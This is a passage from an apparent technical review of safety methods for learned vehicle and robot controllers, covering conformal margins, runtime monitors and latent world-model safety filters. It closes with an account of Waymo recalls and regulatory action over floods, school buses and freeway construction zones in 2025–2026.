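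The planner's tests used ORCA, a simulator for agents that avoid each other as they move. The controlled vehicle drives along a two-lane corridor while two agents approach it, one in each lane. In the original calibration data, the agents stay near the middle of their lanes, 0.5 units either side of the centre line. In ten test settings, they move slightly faster and drift towards the centre line, or across it in the later settings. The system identifies the setting from the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

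A planner that chose its whole route at the start often broke the safety constraint when it used the original calibration data. Generated data without the extra enlargement still led to some violations. With the enlargement, the planner achieved near-perfect safety and reached the 90% coverage target in all ten settings. Replanning at every step also reduced collisions, even for planners whose margins had become too small, because a planner can correct its route as it observes the agents' movements.

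The evidence for unfamiliar conditions is narrow. The diffusion model was trained on every second one of the ten settings, so four of the five unseen settings lie between two that were in its training data. The amount of enlargement also has to come from recordings made in the new conditions or similar ones because, as Rahaman and Deshmukh acknowledge, nobody can know the size of a shift without some prior knowledge. The system detects a change only if it affects the quantity the system observes. If the agents began to brake suddenly without moving sideways, it would generate errors for the wrong conditions.

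Computing time may also be a problem. Planning alone took an average of 42 ms per step. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, the total stayed below half a second, which the paper describes as fast enough for real-time use. But the simulation advances by an eighth of a second per step, so a planner that took close to half a second would fall several steps behind.

### When people react to the plan

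Pedestrians may react to how the car drives, which the discussion so far has ignored. For example, a pedestrian may wait for a fast car but walk in front of a slow one. If engineers calibrate a margin with a cautious car and then use that margin to plan a more assertive route, the new route changes how people move, and the margin may no longer fit their behaviour. Recalibrating gives a new margin, which leads to another route and another change in behaviour.

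Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, limit how much the margin can change from one plan to the next. The vehicle starts with a margin $r_0$ large enough to be safe. It drives the same plan many times, and the engineers calculate the margin $q_j$ that would have been enough for that plan. Before switching to a plan with a different margin $r_{j+1}$, they add an allowance for people's reactions:

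$$r_{j+1}\;\ge\;q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j| .$$

The constant $\kappa$ combines two sensitivities, how much the plan changes when the margin changes and how much other people's paths change when the plan does. With $\kappa=0.5$, changing the margin by 1 m moves anyone's path by at most 50 cm. If the recordings call for a smaller margin than the current one, the smallest safe choice is

$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

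Suppose the car starts with a 2 m margin, and the recordings show that 0.8 m would have been enough. Switching straight to 0.8 m would shrink the margin by 1.2 m, which could shift people's paths by up to 0.6 m, so the car might then need a margin of 1.4 m. The formula gives 1.2 m instead. This shrinks the margin by 0.8 m, which can shift people's paths by up to 0.4 m, and the 0.8 m from the recordings plus this 0.4 m is 1.2 m. The engineers then record people's reactions to the new plan and repeat the calculation.

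In a simulated test, a car had to keep 0.8 units away from a pedestrian who moved away as it approached. The predictor assumed that the pedestrian would ignore the car. With the allowance, the margin shrank and settled at about 0.78, and both safety and coverage (the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region) stayed at the 90% target. Without the allowance, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered once the plan stopped changing. Fixed margins from the first calibration also lost nearly all their coverage. However, this pedestrian always moved away from the car, so leaving the predicted region would often have increased the distance between them.

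A second simulation had one quadcopter flying among five others. The margin shrank from 8 m to 3.8 m in the first update and to about 1 m by the fifth, and the quadcopter progressed faster towards its goal. None of the methods had a collision, including those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say this is because the other quadcopters were trained to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour in response to the new plans. The test therefore shows that the margin can shrink safely, but not whether the allowance prevents collisions.

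The safety guarantee assumes that a small change in the plan causes a proportionally small change in other people's movements. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may not behave this way. If slowing the car by 1 km/h makes the pedestrian step out instead of waiting, the pedestrian's position changes by several metres, which is too much for any useful value of $\kappa$ to cover. The proof that the margin eventually settles also requires $\kappa$ to be below one third. The quadcopter test used 0.6, so the proof did not apply, although the margin still settled.

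Collecting the data is also a practical problem. Each update used 1,000 runs of the same plan in the pedestrian test and 200 in the quadcopter test. That is easy in a simulator, but a car would have to meet comparable pedestrians hundreds of times before it could change its plan once.

### Predicting violations

A conformal margin can also be part of a runtime monitor for a controller that does its own planning. As in the test with painted road lines, an unusual input doesn't always lead to a violation. Lin and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes made the cart move very differently than it had in training, yet the pole stayed upright.

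Lin and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts whether the vehicle is about to break its safety constraint. At every step, a learned predictor uses the vehicle's last five states to forecast the next five. The monitor finds the smallest distance to an obstacle in the forecast and subtracts the minimum allowed distance. Call the result $\hat\rho_t$. Adaptive conformal inference supplies a margin $C_t$ for the error in $\hat\rho_t$, and the monitor raises an alarm if

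$$\hat\rho_t<C_t .$$

For example, if a car should stay at least 0.3 m from a wall and is forecast to come as close as 0.5 m, $\hat\rho_t$ is 0.2 m. The monitor raises an alarm if the margin is 0.25 m, but not if it is 0.1 m.

When the predictor makes large errors in new conditions, $C_t$ grows and causes many false alarms. The monitor therefore also uses incremental learning. It saves the stretches of driving that it predicted badly, sorts them into groups of similar movements, and trains an additional predictor on each group. It keeps the original predictor and uses whichever predictor's training data best match the vehicle's recent movements, because a predictor retrained on corners became better at corners but worse on straight sections.

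Incremental learning updates only the predictor and leaves the controller's weights unchanged, so the car drives no better than before, and something else has to act on the alarm.

The first case study used a simulated version of the F1/10 car in a square corridor, with one of the controllers from the 2019 verification study. Lin and colleagues removed three or five LiDAR rays or added noise to the distances. In the second, a simulated racing car had learned to drive with one other car on the track and then drove with up to five. The table shows the results for the most severe version of each change. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The last figure in each cell is the average warning time in steps, with a maximum of five.

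| Monitor | F1/10, five rays missing | F1/10, strongest noise | Racing car, five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without margin | 48%, 100%, 2.9 | 79%, 97%, 4.0 | 82%, 71%, 4.2 |
| Ordinary conformal margin | 56%, 85%, 3.1 | 90%, 79%, 4.5 | 90%, 67%, 4.5 |
| Adaptive margin | 56%, 92%, 3.1 | 96%, 61%, 4.8 | 97%, 54%, 4.9 |
| Adaptive margin and incremental learning | 94%, 76%, 4.8 | 98%, 79%, 4.9 | 98%, 59%, 4.9 |

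With noisy distances or more cars, the adaptive margin caught more violations but also caused more false alarms, some of which incremental learning removed. With five rays missing, the adaptive margin caught no more violations than the ordinary one. The share of violations caught rose from 56% to 94%, almost entirely because of incremental learning, while precision fell from 92% to 76%. On the racetrack, about four in ten alarms were still false.

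Lin and colleagues give warning times in steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the original F1/10 study, a warning time of 4.8 steps is just under half a second. At its top speed of 2.4 m/s, the car covers about 1.15 m in that time, which leaves little room for a backup controller to intervene.

The improved recall also depended on training the monitor on earlier drives in the same conditions, and for the missing rays the training put 80% of the weight on drives that ended in a crash. A simulator can easily provide such crashes, but an operator of full-sized cars would have to know about the fault beforehand and simulate it accurately. The first drives after an unexpected fault would have only the adaptive margin. The evaluation left out drives shorter than 25 steps, so it doesn't show how well the monitor works when a car crashes almost immediately.

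Both case studies gave the monitor the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, even when the controller received faulty LiDAR data. This separates predicting violations from sensing, but a real car would often have to work out its position from the same sensors that gave its controller faulty data. If a reflection makes a wall appear 5 m away in the monitor's data too, the monitor will predict a safe drive until the car reaches the wall.

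## Safety filters that rely on a learned world model

Lin and colleagues built a monitor that used a learned predictor to forecast the car's path, but the forecasts did not affect the car's commands. Some controllers instead choose each command by comparing a learned environment model's predictions for the alternatives, or train entirely on such predictions. This makes covariate shift more likely, because the controller tends to pick commands that turn out worse than the model predicts, often ones that the training data barely cover.

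### How a controller finds its model's errors

Suppose a car approaching a parked lorry must stay at least 0.5 m away from it. The controller uses a learned model to predict the gap for each of three actions and picks the action with the largest predicted gap. Engineers fitted the model to 1,000 recorded manoeuvres, in which each measured gap was off by about 1 m. Averaging $n$ measurements reduces the typical error to $1/\sqrt n$ metres. Models A and B in the table were fitted to two different sets of 1,000 recordings.

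| Action | Recordings | True gap | Typical error | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the lorry | 600 | 0.8 m | 0.04 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Pass slowly | 395 | 0.6 m | 0.05 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Swerve past at speed | 5 | 0.4 m | 0.45 m | 0.9 m | −0.1 m (collision) |

With model B, the controller stops behind the lorry, so the error about the swerve does no harm, but with model A it swerves and passes at 0.4 m, which breaks the constraint. A model is as likely to underrate the swerve as to overrate it, but only overrating changes what the car does. The probability of overrating it by more than 0.4 m, which is enough to make the swerve look better than stopping, is about 19%. If the controller could choose from ten such rare manoeuvres with independent errors, there would be an 87% chance that at least one looked better than stopping.

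The model takes the situation and the action as input. Swerves made up 0.5% of the recordings, but with model A the car swerves at every parked lorry. Swerves are therefore 200 times as common in use as in training, so their density ratio (training probability divided by deployment probability) is 0.005. The result of a swerve hasn't changed, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense.

Researchers call the problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof shows that such a pair of policies exists, but not that a controller will end up with the worse one, or how much worse it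 is.

A common remedy is to penalise uncertain predictions, as *MOPO* (2020) does. If the controller subtracts the typical error from each prediction, the swerve in model A scores 0.45 m and stopping scores 0.76 m, so the car stops. Predicting fewer steps ahead also helps, because errors have less time to compound (*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial). In a simulated pendulum task, the rewards predicted by *Dream-MPC* (2026) differed little from the actual ones, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *RENEW* (2026) corrects the model itself, using people's judgements about which of its predictions are obviously wrong.

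### States with no way out

A latent safety filter uses a world model to check commands from any controller. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed it in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to describe in equations, such as sweets spilling out of a bag.

An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state $z$, which in one test was a list of 544 numbers. A transition model predicts the next latent state $\hat z'$ from $z$ and the command $a$. A classifier $\ell(z)$, fitted to images labelled as safe or failed, gives a positive number for a safe state and a negative one for a failure. The filter combines these in a value function:

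$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}\mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The maximum is there because we assume the vehicle uses the best command available, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states. The minimum keeps the worst moment of the run, so a later recovery can't cancel a failure. A negative $V$ means failure is unavoidable. For the car on the wet road that can no longer stop before the obstacle, $\ell$ is still positive but $V$ is negative.

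To make the calculation converge, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ limits how early the filter can detect danger. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 in safe states and −1 in failures, and the vehicle will fail in $k$ steps whatever it does. Then $V=1-2\gamma^k$. $V$ is negative for only the last four steps before the failure when $\gamma=0.85$, but for about the last 6,900 when $\gamma=0.9999$, so designers choose $\gamma$ close to 1.

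Reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions gives an approximation of $V$ and a safety policy that picks the command with the highest value. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the controller's command. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over, as in a shield.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. Using images and the car's heading, the safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting positions, compared with 246 for a version that received the exact position. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over, and the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs. On a physical arm lifting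 an open bag of sweets, the filter made a deliberately poor policy spill about 64% less often, but the policy still spilled sweets in about a quarter of runs.

### Escapes that exist only in the model

The maximum in the value function creates the same weakness as the choice behind the lorry. Suppose a car has three steering commands, and all of them lead to a crash. The model correctly gives the first two a value of −1. The third steers into an area the recordings never covered, and the model wrongly predicts a safe state with a value of 0.9. The value function takes the highest of the three values, so $V$ is 0.9 instead of −1 and the filter doesn't intervene. Earlier states that can lead to this one also get values that are too high. If the safety policy does take over, it picks the third command.

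Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this in a simulation. A car had to avoid a round area and a rectangular one, but the training data lacked examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted a path into the rectangle, it generated images of the car jumping to a safe position outside.

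A check of the predicted state alone can miss such a jump, because the predicted position looks ordinary. When Seo and colleagues used this kind of check on a simulated car, the resulting filter recognised only 56% of unsafe states. It recognised 87% when the check also considered the command.

Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The filter then classified states as unsafe from which the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

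### UNISafe counts unreliable predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next latent state from the current state and the command. As in robust imitative planning, disagreement among the networks is a sign that data are sparse.

Disagreement has to count for less when every network expects a noisy outcome. UNISafe therefore measures the entropy, or spread, of the combined prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual ones. For two networks that predict a single number with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the uncertainty is

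$$u=-\ln\frac{1+e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

With $\Delta=4$, $u$ is about 0.7 if the variance is 1 and about 0.1 if it is 16. The means differ by the same amount in both cases, but noise could explain the difference when the variance is 16.

The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from conformal prediction on runs not used in training. For each of 100 runs of the simulated arm, the researchers found the level that 95% of the steps stayed below, then set the threshold to the 96th smallest of these levels. With at least 95% probability, a new run of the same kind therefore has at least 95% of its steps below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but not missed alarms in unfamiliar ones, because the calibration runs include no unfamiliar conditions. In one test with the simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised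 from 95% to 43%.

UNISafe then replaces $\ell$ in the value function with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the prediction counts as a failure even if the predicted state looks safe. In the steering example, with $\epsilon=0.5$, $u=0.7$ and $\kappa=1$, the third command gets a value of at most −0.2 instead of 0.9. All three commands now have negative values, so the filter detects the danger and can intervene at an earlier state, while the car still has a real way out.

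The table shows how often each test ended in failure. In the block task, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. The harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Test | No filter | Latent filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 181 difficult starts | – | 37% | 18% |
| Simulated blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% |
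| Simulated blocks, imitation-learned policy | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Simulated blocks, harder version | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Physical Jenga tower, 50 replayed collapses | 100% | 82% | 8% |

The car gained from UNISafe only on difficult starts, where it was heading towards the obstacle. Over all of the roughly 10,000 starts from which the car could stay safe, the filter without uncertainty succeeded in 98% and UNISafe in 97%. The two filters also classified states equally well when the recordings included 500 random drives, some of them into the obstacle.

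On the standard block task, UNISafe overrode 38% of commands, compared with 7% for the ordinary latent filter. The arm ran out of time in 8% of runs with UNISafe and 1% with the latent filter. Task success rose only from 68% to 72%, so most of the prevented failures became runs in which nothing fell but the arm didn't finish. A version of UNISafe that didn't distinguish noise from missing data failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but ran out of time in 28%. CQL and COMBO, two methods that lower the value of unfamiliar actions without estimating uncertainty, failed in 33% and 41% of runs.

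In the Jenga test, the researchers replayed commands that had previously made the tower collapse. The result shows that UNISafe can interrupt such commands on a real arm, but it does not show how often an operator could still finish the game.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model's predictions can be wrong or biased even in situations that its training data cover. The networks can then make the same wrong prediction, which keeps $u$ low. The method also assumes that the vehicle starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances occur.

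### Comparing predictions with new images

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the world model's errors while the robot is moving. At each step, the encoder computes the latent state $z_t$ from the new image. The filter compares it with the state $\hat z_t$ that the model predicted one step earlier:

$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert .$$

Adaptive conformal inference, the method that adjusted the pedestrian margin after each miss, turns recent errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$. The filter then looks for the worst value within that distance of the next predicted state:

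$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\,\le\,\min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})}V(z).$$

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below, and the value falls by 0.5 per unit of distance in the most dangerous direction. With a radius of 0.2, the worst value is 0.3 and the filter allows the command. With a radius of 0.8, the worst value is 0 and the filter switches to the safety policy. The limit $q_{\max}$, which comes from calibration runs, keeps the search from going too far into latent states that match no physical situation. The filter starts with this maximum radius and can reduce it as observations accumulate.

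In Cao and Bansal's first test, the dynamics changed when a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the networks in its ensemble had learned only the old dynamics and still made similar predictions. The prediction error $e_t$ rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area, and the new filter steered it away in time. A third filter, ACoFi, also failed. It checks whether the value function is consistent with its own predictions, and a function learned from a wrong model can pass that check. The paper shows example drives for this test but doesn't report a collision rate.

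The second test used a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. The researchers then delayed the images or changed the time step so that it no longer matched the world model's. Under these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and the arm stalled. The new filter completed the task most often and had far fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter.

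In the third test, a physical robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded successes and failures with four different filters, in 480 runs. When the commands jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures. When the images arrived ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

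The method's formal guarantee is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, it says that with at least 95% probability, the error exceeds the radius in at most

$$0.2+0.1+\frac{17}{T}$$

of $T$ steps. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47%. The bound also applies to prediction errors, not to failures, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can break this assumption if the calibration runs contain no recovery manoeuvres.

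### Early warnings and needless interventions

UNISafe can react to an unfamiliar command before the vehicle carries it out. If a controller proposes a swerve that is missing from the training recordings, the ensemble's predictions of the result can diverge, and the filter can block the swerve. On a slippery road that looks dry, the images and commands are familiar, so UNISafe may give no warning.

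Cao and Bansal's filter can detect the slippery road only after the car has started to slide. With their settings and starting from the initial miss rate, the radius reaches its maximum after at most five misses in a row. It may reach a useful size sooner, because recent large errors also increase it. At 20 m/s and ten updates a second, the car covers 10 m in five steps, so the filter may react too late if the obstacle is closer than that. Its safety policy also learned from the uncorrected world model, so it may choose a command whose safety the model overestimates.

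UNISafe's caution is more of a drawback when the surroundings are unfamiliar but harmless. In their car test, Seo and colleagues had to use the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside a mapped square. Otherwise, the filter would have treated leaving the square as dangerous, although it was a safe way to avoid the obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter does not have to intervene in an unfamiliar area as long as its predictions are right. However, the evidence that it interrupts less often comes from its developers, and mainly from one simulated arm task.

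Some needless interventions come from the latent state rather than from how a filter handles uncertainty. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and commands into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes a single decision per cell must block all ten to block the dangerous one. The paper defines the overlap as the share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed cells. This kind of filter must refuse at least that share of safe actions to block every dangerous action in the data.

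The experiment simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block in a random position. It compared three ways of producing the latent state, each with a classifier calibrated to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The classifiers could make different decisions within a cell, so they refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions near the block accepted | Goals reached |
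|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of runs and the block in 11%. The separate encoder reduced these collision rates to 6% and 1%.

The world model's latent state left out the block almost completely, even though the block was visible in the images. The filter therefore accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, while still meeting its 2% target on average. UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter also work from a world model's latent state, so if the encoder leaves out an obstacle, a larger radius or a stricter threshold cannot recover its position. Both use a type of world model that learns to reconstruct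 its images, which may preserve more detail than the one Mootz and colleagues tested. Mootz and colleagues' results come from one maze and one world model.

A better encoder can't help if the sensor doesn't detect the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) compares two filters for a simulated vehicle that has to leave a hot area before it overheats. One filter receives only ordinary camera images, while the other also receives infrared images.

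### From robot arms to vehicles

None of the four main studies tested a filter on a physical vehicle.

| Study | Simulated vehicle or ball | Simulated arm | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Car and obstacle | Lifting a block | Bag of sweets |
| Seo and colleagues | Car and obstacle | Removing a block | Jenga |
| Cao and Bansal | Car on a slippery area | Globe and vase | Tomato and dustpan |
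| Mootz and colleagues | Ball in a maze | – | – |

The car simulations were also simple, with no traffic and, in the first two studies, only three steering commands. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested a filter that changes commands smoothly instead of replacing them, again on a simulated car and a physical arm. Without the filter, the car avoided collisions in only 41% of its runs.

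A robot arm can often stop when its filter has no reliable command left, and one version of UNISafe does this if even the safety policy's command is too uncertain. Mootz and colleagues' ball could also brake to a standstill, and once stopped it hit nothing in the 2,500 cases they checked. A car at 20 m/s on the wet road needs 50 m to stop, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Filters for these vehicles have to intervene while a command with a predictable result is still available. The vehicle also keeps moving while the filter computes. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 ms per step and UNISafe about 17 ms, and a car at 20 m/s travels almost half a metre in the extra 23 ms.

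## Robotaxis and driver assistance on public roads, 2024 to 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. Both companies' vehicles have behaved dangerously in uncommon driving conditions, such as floods, roadworks and fog.

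The evidence on these cases comes from recalls and investigations. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if a software update has already fixed it. The manufacturer writes the recall report, so it gives the company's own account of what went wrong. NHTSA can also open an investigation, but opening one doesn't establish that a defect exists.

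None of these documents names covariate shift as a cause. In its recall reports on floods, school buses and construction zones, Waymo left the cause field blank and didn't state which of the components involved were learned. To attribute an incident to covariate shift, an investigator would have to know which component made the error and how often similar inputs occurred in its training data.

### A car that slowed down for a flood

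On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

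The car therefore didn't mistake the water for dry road, which would have been the simplest covariate-shift explanation. The error came later, either in estimating the water's depth or in deciding how to respond. A depth estimate learned mostly from puddles could be too low for a flood, and that would still be covariate shift. But the software may also have required stronger evidence before stopping on a fast road, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. That would be a design decision, and more flood images in the training data wouldn't necessarily change it. Waymo described the defect as limited to faster roads, which fits the second explanation slightly better but doesn't rule out the first.

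On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operating domain of all the affected vehicles. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. A company that owns its whole fleet can apply such limits within hours, without retraining. The approach is similar to covering the reflective surfaces in the F1/10 corridor, except that Waymo has to predict where the hazard will be. If one in 50 of the roads it avoids floods, it gives up 49 passable roads for each flooded one. Looser limits would keep more passable roads in service, but also more flooded ones.

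The April limits may have been too loose. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times for *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* that floods on faster roads were "an area of improvement" and that it was working on additional software safeguards. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report on 6 May.

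### School buses and a change to the predictor

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software has a feature that moves a car out of the way when it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The feature had not caused this problem before the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

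The update changed the predictions that the rest of the software received, although the buses themselves had not changed. This is probably closer to concept shift than to covariate shift, because a prediction that the car was blocking a bus was usually a good reason to move before the update but was more often wrong afterwards. It still resembles covariate shift inside the vehicle, since one component's update changed the inputs to another. In either case, an update that improves one component can make earlier tests of another component less informative.

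Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to fix software that let them illegally pass school buses. It knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and no collisions, and it had installed a fix on every affected car by 17 November. Waymo said the changes made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). However, the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after the update. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

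On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars, to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

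The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost twelve months passed between the fix and the query. If the fix had cut the number of incidents per month by 75%, and NHTSA had counted incidents right up to the query, 60% of them would still have come after the fix. To measure the effect, investigators would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the fix. Whatever their cause, the later incidents show that the fix didn't eliminate the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

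Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure, because a car can pass a bus without being cited. According to Waymo's recall report, the first known incident, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation.

Some of the later incidents may also have had a different cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a second-hand account on a news aggregator, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026. It drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If this account is accurate, a person made the mistake, and neither a better predictor nor an OOD monitor on the car's inputs would have prevented it.

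### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had several rounds of problems on freeways in 2026. The company described the first two in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers its June recall of 3,871 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the later ones from Waymo's November filings, which covered 4,488 cars.

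| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs that closed the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones | Restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June |
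| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | – |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes | Suspended freeway rides in all its markets on 11 November |

In the June report, Waymo gave two possible reasons for the entries into construction zones. The software may not have recognised the zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo joined these reasons with "and/or", so the report doesn't establish how many entries each one explains.

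A failure to recognise a construction zone would fit covariate shift if the signs and cones looked unlike those in the training data. Waymo launched its freeway service only in 2025, so its cars may have had little experience of freeway roadworks, but the report contains no figures on this. If the software recognised the cones and still sent the car between them to avoid another vehicle, the error can be explained without unfamiliar images.

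An earlier recall more clearly involved a failure to detect objects. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers because the software sometimes failed to detect them, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes months after fixing problem*. Covariate shift is still only one possible cause. A thin chain is hard for a sensor to detect, so a system could miss chains even if they were common in its training data.

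The June software update addressed both of Waymo's explanations for the construction-zone entries. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that entered one. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance even if the software has not confirmed that the car is in a construction zone. At the dry-road deceleration of 8 m/s² used for the braking car, a vehicle needs 56 m to stop from 30 m/s and 14 m from 15 m/s.

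Elliot Slade was riding in a taxi in May when it drove through a construction zone. He told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

The update didn't keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. On 5 November, three of them entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

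On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued freeway tests with specialists at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its service on city streets continued.

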